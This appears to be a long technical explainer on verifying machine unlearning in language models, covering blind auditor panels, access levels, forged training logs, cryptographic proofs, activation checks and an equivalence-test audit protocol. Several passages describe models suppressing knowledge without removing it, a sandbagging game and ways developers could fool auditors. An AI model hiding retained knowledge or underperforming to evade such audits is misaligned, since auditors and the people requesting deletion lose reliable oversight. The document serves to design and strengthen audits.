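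As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which auditors had to decide which unlabelled models still held supposedly unlearned knowledge. A few studies include parts of this design.

The closest thing to a blind test of unlearning is one round of a game in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025). The red team tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter from one of two copies of Llama 2, and the blue team had to find out which copy was different and how. Standard benchmarks didn't help. After a strong hint, the blue team compared how predictable a list of book titles was to each model, and saw that one model lacked knowledge of the Harry Potter books. But the blue team only had to find the altered model, not determine whether the knowledge was gone or merely suppressed, and the red team may not have known either. There was also only one pair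 of models, so the blue team had a 50% chance of picking the right one by guessing.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested an automated verifier on image classifiers, knowing which ones had undergone unlearning. The verifier was right 98.9% of the time when the unlearning request covered a whole class of pictures and 94.9% of the time when it covered individual pictures. However, it only had to detect whether the developer had carried out unlearning at all. Models that had gone through an approximate method counted as unlearned even if traces of the pictures remained in them.

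Sarmasarkar and colleagues also hid random assignments from their auditor, but to measure the unlearning method, not the auditor.

### A panel of models with known contents

To measure an auditor's error rates, somebody needs to build a reference panel, a set of models whose contents the maker knows and the auditor doesn't. It should have three kinds of model:

- **Models that never learned the facts.** The maker plants invented facts in the other models' training data and leaves them out here. These models should then go through the same unlearning procedure as the suppressing ones. Otherwise auditors could get the right answers just by noticing which models somebody had tried to change.
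- **Models that suppress the facts.** They fail ordinary questions, but the maker can prove that the facts are still there by bringing the answers back without supplying them. The red team in the sandbagging game had to meet a similar condition. Deeb and Roger's model with the hidden birthdays would qualify too.
- **Models that hold the facts openly.** They answer plain questions correctly. An auditor who misses one of these has a faulty test.

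The first and third kinds are easy to make, and Dorna and colleagues have already trained 30 small models of each to compare scoring methods. But a panel also needs the second kind, because an auditor could classify every model of the other two kinds correctly and still fail on it. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026) argue mathematically in *SMI* that unlearned items look different inside a model from items it never trained on. A membership test that has learned to separate trained from never-trained items can therefore wrongly treat unlearned items as forgotten.

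The person who hands out the models should shuffle them, remove their labels and keep the number of each kind secret. Auditors who know that half the models are of one kind might adjust their verdicts to match, as some firearms examiners did in the 2023 test.

### What ten models can show

Suppose a panel has ten models, and an auditor gives these verdicts:

| Kind of model | Number | "Knowledge remains" | "Knowledge is gone" |
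|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Suppresses the facts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Holds the facts openly | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The false alarm rate and the miss rate on suppressing models are both 1 in 4, or 25%. Including the two open models would lower the miss rate to 1 in 6, or 17%, even though the auditor would be no better at catching suppressing models, which is the difficult part of the job. The report should therefore give separate miss rates for suppressing and open models.

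Eight correct verdicts out of ten is limited evidence of an auditor's skill, because somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. The miss and false-alarm rates are even less certain. For either rate, one error in four cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%.

That uncertainty carries over to real audits. If an auditor with miss and false-alarm rates of 25% clears a model that had a 50% chance of still holding the knowledge, that chance falls to 25%. But the panel's results are also consistent with miss rates of 1% and 81%. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, the chance after clearance would be about 1% with the lower miss rate and about 52% with the higher one, which would make the verdict useless.

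Together, the sandbagging game and its practice round also used ten models. In the practice round, which used easier models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on the other three. Combined with phase 2 of the main game, that makes two misses out of four and two false alarms out of six. The confidence intervals are 7% to 93% for the miss rate and 4% to 78% for the false alarm rate, and they don't account for the difference in difficulty. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team.

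Even a perfect score on ten models would leave an auditor's error rates uncertain. If the auditor catches all four suppressing models, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 53%. To bring that limit below 10%, it would have to catch all of 29 suppressing models, or at least 45 of 46. Showing a false alarm rate below 10% takes the same number of never-trained models, so a useful panel needs at least 58 models, plus a few that hold the facts openly.

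These numbers hold only if the models are independent, so the maker should vary the original model, the unlearning method and the type of fact. AuditBench has a similar limitation, since its 896 runs per set of tools cover only 14 behaviours.

Dorna and colleagues' experiment shows that a panel of sixty small models is affordable, but the results might not hold for large ones. Human auditors can't be tested on the same panel again once they have seen the answers, so the panel's maker would have to keep the answers secret or train new models for each round. An automated auditor can start each round with no memory of earlier ones, as long as neither the models nor their labels are in its training data.

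## What the auditor must be able to see

An auditor's error rates hold only for the kind of access the auditor had during the blind test. An auditor who catches nine out of ten models that suppress knowledge without unlearning it when allowed to retrain them may catch very few if the developer lets them only question the model. Access also limits which of the developer's claims an auditor can test.

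### Five levels of access

Xue and colleagues divide checks into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its internals. Dividing these further by what the developer has to give the auditor helps in planning an audit.

| What the auditor gets | Tests this makes possible | What stays untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Plain, reworded and adversarial questions | Whether a fact that never comes out is gone or suppressed |
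| Answers with probabilities | Truth ratio, membership inference, ranking a planted number among the alternatives | Whether two models with the same outputs hold the same knowledge |
| Internal activations | Comparing how the model processes forgotten and retained items | Whether more training would bring the knowledge back |
| Weights, with permission to retrain | Relearning tests, resetting neurons, running the model without the developer's filters | Whether a particular document was in the training data |
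| Training records | Checking what went in and how often, replaying training steps, training a retain-only model | Whether the records are true |

An auditor can sometimes fail a developer just by questioning the model, but seeing the model's output probabilities makes the tests more sensitive. *TAPE* (2025) uses the change in these probabilities to estimate how much information about the deleted items was removed by unlearning. But Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gave nearly the same probabilities as one that had never learned Korean, and only retraining exposed the difference.

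Permission to retrain the model is separate from access to its weights. A developer might let the auditor run the model on the developer's servers but not change it. That rules out relearning tests, which are the best available way to tell whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

Training records let an auditor find other documents that point to the same fact, such as the wedding notice, and confirm that the planted facts got past the developer's filters. They don't show what the model retains now. But if the developer claims to have removed a record's influence, the auditor needs the training records, however good the tests on the weights are.

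### The same model with or without a record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has unlearned a particular record. Training software rarely handles one record at a time. It usually takes a batch of b records and averages their effects:

w_new = w_old − η · (1/b) · [∇ℓ(x₁; w_old) + … + ∇ℓ(x_b; w_old)]

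Each training step updates the weights using only the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a developer has kept a log of its training run, with the weights after each step and the batch that produced them. Wherever a batch included the songwriter's lyrics, the developer replaces it in the log with a batch that doesn't include them but would have changed the weights almost identically. An auditor who recalculates the steps finds that the results closely match the logged weights. The log now describes a training run without the lyrics, although the developer hasn't changed the model's weights.

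Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If one friend wants a block back, the builder can leave the castle alone and return an identical, unused block lent by another friend.

Large batches make such substitutions easier. Let σ² be the variance of the update across individual records. The probability that the update from a random batch of b records lies further than ε from the overall average is then at most σ² ÷ (bε²). With σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. In an experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes for batches of 1,000 that led to weights about one millionth away from the originals.

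They conclude that the same model can count both as having learned from a record and as never having seen it. Closeness to a model trained only on the retained data therefore can't prove unlearning, so the auditor has to check that the developer carried out a suitable procedure.

An auditor may be able to detect a forged log by repeating its training steps. Even an honest step gives slightly different weights when repeated, because computer chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences on four small models and compared them with the errors that known forgeries leave. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a coarser one called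 bfloat16.

Forgeries were much harder to detect when the forger had to remove only one record from a batch of 100 and the model trained in bfloat16. The error was then sometimes no larger than the noise from honest training. One person asking a language model's developer to delete one page is a similar case, although the largest model in the study had fewer than six million weights. The forger would also have to replace the record every time it came up in training, and some of those replacements left much larger errors.

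A strict check can wrongly fail an honest developer. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who allows an error of 10⁻⁸, the level of noise in an honest run on the auditor's own hardware. An honest developer who trained on a different chip could be off by 10⁻⁶ and would fail.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They show that data able to imitate a given training step to within ε are extremely rare. Under certain assumptions, their share of all possible data shrinks like

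ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, this is 10⁻²⁰, apart from a constant factor. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which an auditor might notice. But real training data isn't a random draw from everything possible. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and each copy is a ready-made substitute for the others.

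### Where the argument stops

Thudi and colleagues' argument is about whether data influenced a model, and it is much weaker against a claim about what the model knows. Forging a log doesn't change the weights, so a model that could give Ilse's address before the forgery can still give it afterwards. The auditor can show that the address is still there without knowing which document it came from.

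Planted facts limit the argument even for single records. Thudi and colleagues count a model as obtainable without a record if some sequence of batches could have produced it, however unlikely that sequence is. But if a model ranks a newspaper's hidden nine-digit number first among the billion possibilities, the match is unlikely to be an accident, whatever the log contains, because the newspaper drew the number itself.

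Even with access to the weights, an auditor can prove that a fact is present but not that it is absent. A failed search only makes absence more likely, by an amount that depends on the auditor's miss rate. Auditing the procedure doesn't prove absence either. A developer could retrain without Ilse's blog while an auditor watched every step, and the new model might still answer "probably Visby". Ilse therefore needs an audit of the model, while the songwriter needs an audit of the procedure because she objects to the use of her recordings.

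### What a cryptographic proof establishes

Developers are reluctant to let outsiders watch their training, and a zero-knowledge proof offers a way round this. It lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it. For unlearning, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its training data and its model. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing but that the developer can't later match to different data or weights.
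2. The developer retrains without the forget set.
3. Software turns the training calculation into a long list of equations and produces a proof that they all hold.
4. The auditor checks the proof, usually in less than a second.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. Its proof shows that the unlearning procedure ran correctly and that the deleted record is not in the new training set.

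Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, give each record a hidden bit, which is 1 if the record counts and 0 if the developer must leave it out. Each training step then uses

(b₁·∇ℓ(x₁; w) + … + b_N·∇ℓ(x_N; w)) ÷ (b₁ + … + b_N)

so a record with a zero contributes nothing, and the proof doesn't reveal which records those are. To prevent the kind of substitution that Thudi and colleagues describe, publicly verifiable random numbers choose the batches. This doesn't help if the data contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the copy has almost the same effect on the weights. The system can flag such copies, but they may belong to other people, and Wang and colleagues leave open what to do about them.

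Their test network had four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds. The computation needed rises quickly for models of any practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a comparison that includes two earlier systems that prove training steps, ZKAudit and Kaizen. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives a figure for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

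| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One training step (ZKAudit) | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds |
| One training step (Kaizen) | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| One step of light fine-tuning | Language model | About 17 seconds |
| One reading of a 512-token text, no training | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
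| One reading of a 512-token text, no training | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years for a model roughly 800 times smaller than the 8-billion-weight Llama models in earlier sections. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of unlearning as more suitable for simpler models. *ZK-APEX* (2025) adds that a developer who can choose the batches may produce a valid-looking proof for a model that still holds the information.

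Light fine-tuning is more practical to prove. Ten thousand steps would take about 47 hours to prove, so a developer that unlearns this way could prove that it ran the method it described. The proof would not show whether the method removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

Liang and colleagues' method involves no training. The developer commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then returns the model's loss on those texts, with a proof that the committed weights produced it. An auditor could use this to test planted facts and never-trained controls without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't adjust the model to suit the texts. Producing the proofs would take about 36 hours for a thousand 512-token texts and a model with 13 billion weights.

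That estimate is optimistic, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results. Their proofs also apply to a rounded copy of the weights, and rounding can bring back knowledge that had seemed forgotten. Above all, a proven loss is still only an output, so it doesn't replace a relearning test. It gives the auditor the second level of access, with more certainty about which model produced the output.

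### Comparing a model's internals before and after

A dishonest developer can pass tests based only on outputs, because it controls everything the auditor receives. The verifier that Zhou and colleagues propose therefore examines the model's internal activity. It needs the models from before and after unlearning, the forget set, and an equally large sample of retained data. When the request is to forget individual images, the retained sample comes from the same classes as those images.

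The auditor runs both models on every picture and measures four kinds of change:

- which units inside the network respond most strongly
- the direction of the whole pattern of activity
- which other pictures produce the most similar patterns
- how closely the picture still fits in with others of its kind

Any update to a model changes its internal activity, so for each measure the verifier subtracts the average change on retained pictures from the average change on forgotten ones. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. It accepts the unlearning only if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed a threshold from the shuffled data.

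The verifier was 98.9% accurate for whole classes and 94.9% for individual pictures, but its accuracy depends heavily on the retained data. In one set of tests, leaving that data out lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual pictures. The verifier also usually rejected models that had been given extra training on the forget set, which changed their behavior on the right pictures but strengthened what they had learned instead of removing it.

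A further experiment is less reassuring. Zhou and colleagues had a developer carry out only part of a request and counted how often the verifier accepted the result:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

So a developer that ignored a quarter of the request would usually pass. The auditor could then certify a model that still contains one in four of the songwriter's songs.

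The verifier also looks for a change in the model, which doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. RMU disturbs a model's internal activity on the forget set, so a model treated with it might well pass, even though retraining brings back much of what RMU hides. Zhou and colleagues tested only fairly small image classifiers. They also assume that the auditor's software is reading the real model, and leave open how to confirm that it is the one the developer has deployed.

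### A signal trained in for the auditor

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want language model developers to be able to show evidence of deletion. Their signal is the gap between the original and the unlearned model. For an answer y₁, …, y_n to a question x,

G = (1/n) · Σ [log P_original(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) − log P_unlearned(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})]

If G is large for the forget set and close to zero for the retain set, the developer can identify exactly which data it unlearned. Tiwary and colleagues use AUC to measure how well G separates the two sets.

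Some methods leave no clear gap in G between the forget set and the retain set, so an extra training stage creates one. It pushes G towards at least 6 on the forget set, which makes each token of the old answer about 400 times less probable on average, and keeps G near zero on the retain set. For gradient ascent on a tenth of TOFU's authors, this stage raised the AUC from 0.62 to 1.

This shows that a procedure ran and which data it targeted, but not that the knowledge is gone. RMU scored 0.999 without the extra stage, although it often only hides knowledge. A claim of removal also needs a comparison with a model that never saw the data, which the signal doesn't make. Such a model would still find many of the words in an answer fairly probable, so a gap of 6 may be much larger than real ignorance would produce. And the developer calculates G from two models that the person who asked for deletion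 can't see.

The second stage weakens the evidence further. The *original* model writes the answers that users receive, and the unlearned model is only a detector. If the gap on a draft is too large, the system discards the draft and tries again with the offending words blocked. However well this works, it is an output filter, because the original weights are still in use and still hold everything they did before.

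*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) certifies something similar for image models. The method trains one model with many small, fixed matrices called passports, each of which makes the model ignore certain classes or pictures. To "forget", the developer releases a version with the right passport built in. An authority that holds the private training matrices can reconstruct the passport and confirm which one is active, but the developer can still run its own copy with a different one.

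### What an audit can give away

Every check that compares a model before and after unlearning creates a privacy risk, because the differences between the two versions contain information about what the developer removed. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an auditing method that learns to infer features of the deleted data from these differences. An auditor can use it to measure what has leaked, but anyone else with access to both versions can use it to infer the same features.

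Tiwary and colleagues' results for their signal show the conflict. They measured how well an outsider could tell a model's answers about deleted data from its other answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. For gradient ascent, the stage that widens the gap raised the score from 0.10 to 0.30. The filter then lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. But they warn that someone with the weights could use the gap to extract the data that people had asked the developer to delete, so the technique is unsuitable for models with public weights.

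The auditor also has to know what to look for. To check that a model has forgotten Ilse's address, Ilse or the developer must give it to another organisation. And the developer has to keep the old model, which still holds the address, until the audit is over. Planted facts avoid much of this privacy risk because they describe invented people, but they only test the unlearning method and can't show what happened to Ilse's own data.

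### Auditors inside the company

Outside organisations already test AI companies' models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has tested some of OpenAI's. They test mainly for dangerous abilities and behaviour, not for failed unlearning.

An unlearning auditor who has to retrain the model and read the training records needs deep access. Auditors could get it by working inside the company, much as regulators station examiners inside large banks. The weights and records would then never have to leave the developer's servers.

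The developer would probably want to remove confidential material from the auditor's report, so the developer and auditor should agree before the audit on what may be redacted. The developer could reasonably remove Ilse's address from the published report, but not the number of facts that came back after retraining, because readers couldn't check the verdict without it.

An evaluator inside the company is also better placed to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if anyone alters a single number. The auditor records the hash during the audit, and someone with server access later checks that the servers load a file with the same hash.

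An auditor without access to the servers can send the same questions to the public service and the audited copy and compare the probabilities, if the service provides them. Small differences may come from rounding or different chips, so the auditor first needs to know how much copies of the same model differ. Cryptographic proofs can also show that an answer came from the committed weights. Liang and colleagues cite several such systems, designed to catch companies that replace an advertised model with a cheaper one. Each proof takes a minute or two, which would be practical for spot checks but not for every user.

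Even a matching hash covers only the file the auditor tested. Under Tiwary and colleagues' design, an auditor could examine the unlearned model thoroughly and confirm that it was running on the servers, while users got their answers from the original model running alongside it. The auditor therefore has to trace an answer through the whole system, including any second model, filter or hidden instruction, and repeat the check after every update to the model.

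## A verification protocol, step by step

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run a complete audit of an unlearning claim, from planting the facts to publishing the verdict. Researchers have tested most of the parts separately. Wei and colleagues planted facts at random before pretraining, Deeb and Roger developed the relearning test, and the Houston laboratory has sent mock cases through ordinary channels for years. The procedure below joins these parts, but the combination is untested:

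1. The developer writes down what it claims to have removed, and how hard someone may try to get it back.
2. An independent body, here called the registrar, invents people and facts. It decides at random which ones go into the training data, and seals the list.
3. The developer trains the model, and the registrar checks that the model has learned the planted facts.
4. The registrar asks for some of the planted people to be deleted, using the same channel as real people.
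5. The developer unlearns them and hands over the model. Separate teams of testers each receive one unlabelled model.
6. The testers question their model, retrain it and question it again. Their questions also cover never-trained controls.
7. An analyst applies a decision rule that everyone agreed before the test.
8. The registrar opens the list, publishes the result and repeats the test after each update to the model.

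Zhou and colleagues write that the field still lacks a verification method that is both accurate and broadly applicable. This procedure isn't broadly applicable either, because it needs the developer's cooperation before training starts. In the *TrustErase* protocol for image models, an outside authority does the initial training. A large language model's developer is unlikely to accept that, so in this procedure the registrar supplies only some of the training text.

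### Writing the claim

A testable claim names the facts, the model, the effort and a margin. For example:

> Version 4 no longer holds the home towns of people whose deletion requests we accepted before 1 March. A skilled team given the weights, 50 hours and the home towns of 600 deleted people will guess the towns of other deleted people at most 5 percentage points more accurately than those of people the model never saw.

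The 5 points are the equivalence margin, the largest difference from never-trained controls that still counts as removal. Without a stated margin, nobody can tell whether the model passed. The claim should also state how much recovery effort it covers, because otherwise the developer can dismiss any successful recovery as having taken unreasonable effort.

### Sealing the list

The registrar could cheat by waiting for the results and then moving the best-remembered people from one group to another. To rule this out, it publishes a cryptographic commitment before training:

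code = H(list, salt)

H is a hash function and the salt is a long random number. After the audit, the registrar publishes the list and the salt, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that no entry has changed.

The salt matters most if the registrar seals each person's entry separately, so that it can open part of the list and keep the rest sealed for later. Each entry then has only two possible coin-toss results. Without a salt, a developer who knew the rest of the entry could hash both versions and see which one matched.

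A seal shows that the list hasn't changed, but not that the coin tosses were fair. To show that they were, the registrar can seal a secret number before a public random event, such as a lottery draw. Each person's coin toss then comes from hashing the secret number, the lottery result and the person's place on the list. The registrar can't control the tosses because it sealed its number before the draw, and the developer can't work them out without that number. These steps don't help if someone at the registrar leaks the list.

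The invented names also need checking against real ones. Wei and colleagues searched their training data for text that matched what they planned to plant, and removed 7,540 documents. They dropped some short texts that were likely to match by accident. If an invented name matches a real person's, the registrar should drop the name instead of removing the person's page.

### Getting the facts in and the requests out

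The registrar could put the profiles on public websites and wait for the developer to collect them. The developer would then be blind to the planting, but other companies would collect the profiles too, and the registrar couldn't control how many copies passed the developer's filters. It's more practical to give the file to one employee who mixes it into the training data and has no part in unlearning.

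The developer may ask for proof of identity before acting on a deletion request, and an invented person has none. Houston solved a similar problem by getting police officers to lend their names to mock requests. The developer's employee who checks identities could agree to let the mock requests through and tell nobody. Real volunteers could also each publish one random detail about themselves, such as the name of a pet they never had, and later request its deletion using their own identity documents.

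The number of requests may be harder to hide. Suppose the audit needs 1,100 of them, and the registrar follows Houston's target of 5% of the normal workload. A developer with 5,000 real requests a month would get 250 mock ones, so sending all 1,100 would take about four and a half months. For a developer with only 100 real requests a month, it would take 18 years. A small developer would have to accept a declared test for most of the facts, plus a few blind requests to check that it handles ordinary requests the same way. If the testers recover nothing from 60 blind requests, the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate is about 5%.

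### Who is blind to what

| Who | What they know | What they must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The full list and which model is which | Nothing is hidden, so it takes no part in testing |
| Developer's unlearning staff | That some requests may be tests | Which requests are tests, and who the controls are |
| Testers | The claim, the questions, and the answers for the retraining group | Which other people were in the training data, and which model they have |
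| Analyst | Scores for two groups, labelled A and B | Which group is the deleted one |

The registrar prepares three models: the version before unlearning, the version after it, and a copy of the first in which the registrar has suppressed the facts. Each team gets only one, because a team with both the old and the new version could test which people the old one has information about and so identify the controls.

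The suppressed copy tests whether the auditors can find hidden knowledge. If the team working on it recovers nothing, the audit is void, because the same methods could have missed hidden knowledge in the developer's model. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes the same danger in medicine. When a trial sets out to show that two treatments work equally well, sloppy work makes them look more alike and so favours the hoped-for result. Similarly, an auditor who retrains the developer's model too gently makes it more likely to pass.

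When retraining, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, made six passes over the facts at each rate, and reported the best score. The best of 36 results will sometimes be high by chance, so a team should choose its settings using part of the retraining group, then use them once on the people whose results count toward the final score.

### What no recoveries in 300 questions means

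Suppose the testers ask an open question about each of 300 deleted people, and the model gets none right. If the true recovery rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives approximately the same bound.

If a developer has processed 100,000 deletions, a 1% bound still allows for about 1,000 people whose details the same questions would bring out. The bound also doesn't cover facts that only retraining would uncover.

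The calculation requires 300 different people. If the registrar invents 15 people and the testers ask 20 questions about each, the answers aren't independent, because unlearning may remove or miss a person's whole profile. In the extreme case, the testers have only 15 independent observations, and the upper bound is 18%.

For cases in between, divide the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per person. ρ is 0 if the answers about one person are independent, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, 300 questions are worth only about 45.

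A model can also use one fact about a person to recall another. In one of Wei and colleagues' models, 16 copies of a biography were enough for almost perfect recall of a detail when the prompt included the rest of the text, but recall was much lower when the prompt included only the name. The registrar should therefore split the groups by person, and the testers should score one fact per person.

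### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

After retraining, the testers use four-option questions. Say the model gets 27% right on 300 deleted people and 25% on 300 controls. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 300 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.6 points

so the 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 7, or about −5 to +9 points.

An ordinary significance test gives p ≈ 0.58, but the data are also compatible with an excess of 9 points, so the developer can't conclude that the deleted facts are no different from facts the model never saw. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on equivalence, 67% of which based the claim on a non-significant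 difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance. In an unlearning audit, this mistake would make it easier for the developer to pass with a smaller test, as TOFU's pass mark does.

Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that no test can show that two rates are exactly equal, because that would take an infinite sample. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference of +5 points or more and the other to rule out a difference of −5 points or less. The model passes only if both differences are ruled out.

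In the example, the first test fails. If the true excess were 5 points, the testers would still see a gap of 2 points or less about 20% of the time.

Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency requires 95% intervals. The calculations here also use 95% intervals, which makes the tests harder to pass.

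### How many facts the test needs

With about 590 people in each group, the interval would narrow to ±5 points. The whole interval has to fit inside the 5-point margin, so the two scores would have to be practically identical. Even a developer that had removed everything would pass only about 3% of the time.

Axelsson reports that designers of equivalence trials commonly aim for a 90% chance of passing when the treatments are equivalent. The next table gives the number of people each group needs to reach 90%.

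| Question format | Margin | True difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 5 points | 0 | 1,950 |
| Four options | 5 points | 2 points | 4,500 |
| Four options | 10 points | 0 | 490 |
| Twenty options | 5 points | 0 | 490 |
| Twenty options | 5 points | 2 points | 1,300 |

Using twenty options instead of four cuts the required sample by three quarters, because lucky guesses add less noise. The required sample depends just as much on the true difference. A developer that leaves a 2-point trace is within the margin, but needs more than twice as many people to prove it as one that leaves no trace.

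A workable design might therefore use 1,800 invented people: 500 whose data is to be deleted and who appear in the final questions, 600 more whose data is to be deleted and who are used for retraining, 500 controls the model never trained on, and 200 planted people the model should remember. The first two groups account for 1,100 deletion requests.

Choosing the margin requires judgement. A common guideline in medicine sets it at no more than half the established treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. The nearest equivalent here, half the gap between the model's score before unlearning and the controls' score, would allow half the facts to remain. It's better to decide what share of the facts may remain and calculate the margin from that. If the model scored 94% before unlearning and the controls score 5%, a score 5 points above the controls' means about 6% of the facts are still there.

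The analyst must count everyone in the group the coin assigned them to, including planted people whom the model never learned properly. Dropping them would mean dropping the matching controls too, and nobody knows which controls the model would have failed to learn. But keeping the poorly learned people makes removal look better than it was, so the registrar should set a minimum score, say 90%, that the model must reach before unlearning, and cancel the test if it doesn't.

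### The decision rule

For a 5-point margin, the rule could be:

| 95% interval for deleted minus control | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −5 and +5 | Removed to within the margin |
| Entirely above +5 | Not removed |
| Above 0, but extends across +5 | Some knowledge remains, amount unclear |
| Entirely below −5 | The model avoids the deleted facts |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

An interval from +1 to +4 shows that a trace of the facts remains, but it counts as a pass because the parties agreed beforehand that a trace of that size was acceptable. The interval from −5 to +9 is inconclusive.

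If the scores are far below the controls', the developer can say that the model isn't giving away the facts, but not that the deleted people's data has no influence, because the model treats those people differently from strangers. The model may also still contain the facts but avoid the right answers.

A pass also requires that the model still remembers the 200 people it was meant to keep.

### Publishing and retesting

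The registrar publishes the claim, the margin, the raw counts for each group and the verdict. Before the test, it must commit to doing so, because both sides may prefer to withhold an inconclusive result or describe it as encouraging. Axelsson writes that reports of medical trials often present inconclusive results as support for the new treatment.

It should also publish every attempt. A model whose true excess is exactly at the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

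Each update needs a new test, since further training can revive suppressed knowledge. The test must always compare the model with never-trained controls, not with the previous version. If each version could be 2 points worse than the last and still pass, ten updates could make the model 20 points worse without any test failing, a problem medical researchers call "biocreep".

If the testers work on the developer's servers, the developer can log the names they ask about and learn which deletion requests were tests. The registrar therefore needs a new group of deleted people for each round. Mixing in questions about real people would make the logs less revealing.

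### A person's data

The protocol measures how well the procedure that handled Ilse Marek's request works on similar facts. It can't directly establish that the model has lost her address. The registrar should plant facts in different numbers of copies, so that readers can look up the result for facts about as common as her address.

This works only for facts the model has learned, and it may not learn a fact from a few copies. *Train Once, Answer All* found no useful signal from ordinary membership tests on text that appeared only a few times. If Ilse's blog had been the only source, the model might never have learned her address.

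But the wedding notice and the running-club page also point to Visby, and the registrar can plant other people whose towns can be inferred this way. Each has a main page that gives their town, plus two pages about other people that imply it. The coin decides whether the main page goes into the training data, and the other two pages always go in. Suppose that after unlearning, the model picks the right town from twenty options for 40% of the people whose main page the developer deleted, 39% of those whose main page it never saw, and 5% of invented people with no pages.

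If the groups were large enough, this result would support the claim that the main pages no longer influence the model. It would also show that the model can still recall or infer the towns of more than a third of these people.

### Hazardous knowledge

For a hazardous subject, the registrar plants harmless stand-ins, such as the melting points of invented minerals. The developer has to know the topic, because it must unlearn the minerals together with the real material, but it doesn't have to know about all the documents.

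The model has trained on all the planted mineral texts, but the registrar gives the developer only half of them to use for unlearning. A third set of minerals never appears in the training data. The testers then compare the model's knowledge of all three groups. Withholding half the texts brings the test closer to the real task, in which dangerous facts come from sources that nobody has fully listed. A method that removes only the minerals on the developer's list would probably also fail to remove dangerous facts that the developer hasn't listed.

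The registrar could imitate a real subject more closely by adding a few dozen small invented fields, each with its own linked documents and practical problems. Facts within a field depend on one another, so the analyst should count each field as one observation. A few dozen observations are enough to detect a bad failure but too few to establish equivalence within 5 points.

The testers should also run the relearning test on real questions. If they use each fifth of Deeb and Roger's 785 WMDP questions in turn as the test group, all 785 contribute to the score, and the interval is about ±3 points. But these questions have no never-trained controls, so a score slightly above the guessing rate would prove little.

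### A model that developers have already trained

Most requests concern existing models that contain no planted facts. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* describes having a single model and no chance to train others as the most constrained and most realistic setting. The auditor can still find evidence that the knowledge remains, but has much less to support a claim that it was removed.

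| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting long, unpredictable text out of the model | The model holds the text | Very little follows |
| Ranking a randomly assigned number | The model holds the number, with a known false alarm rate | Very little follows |
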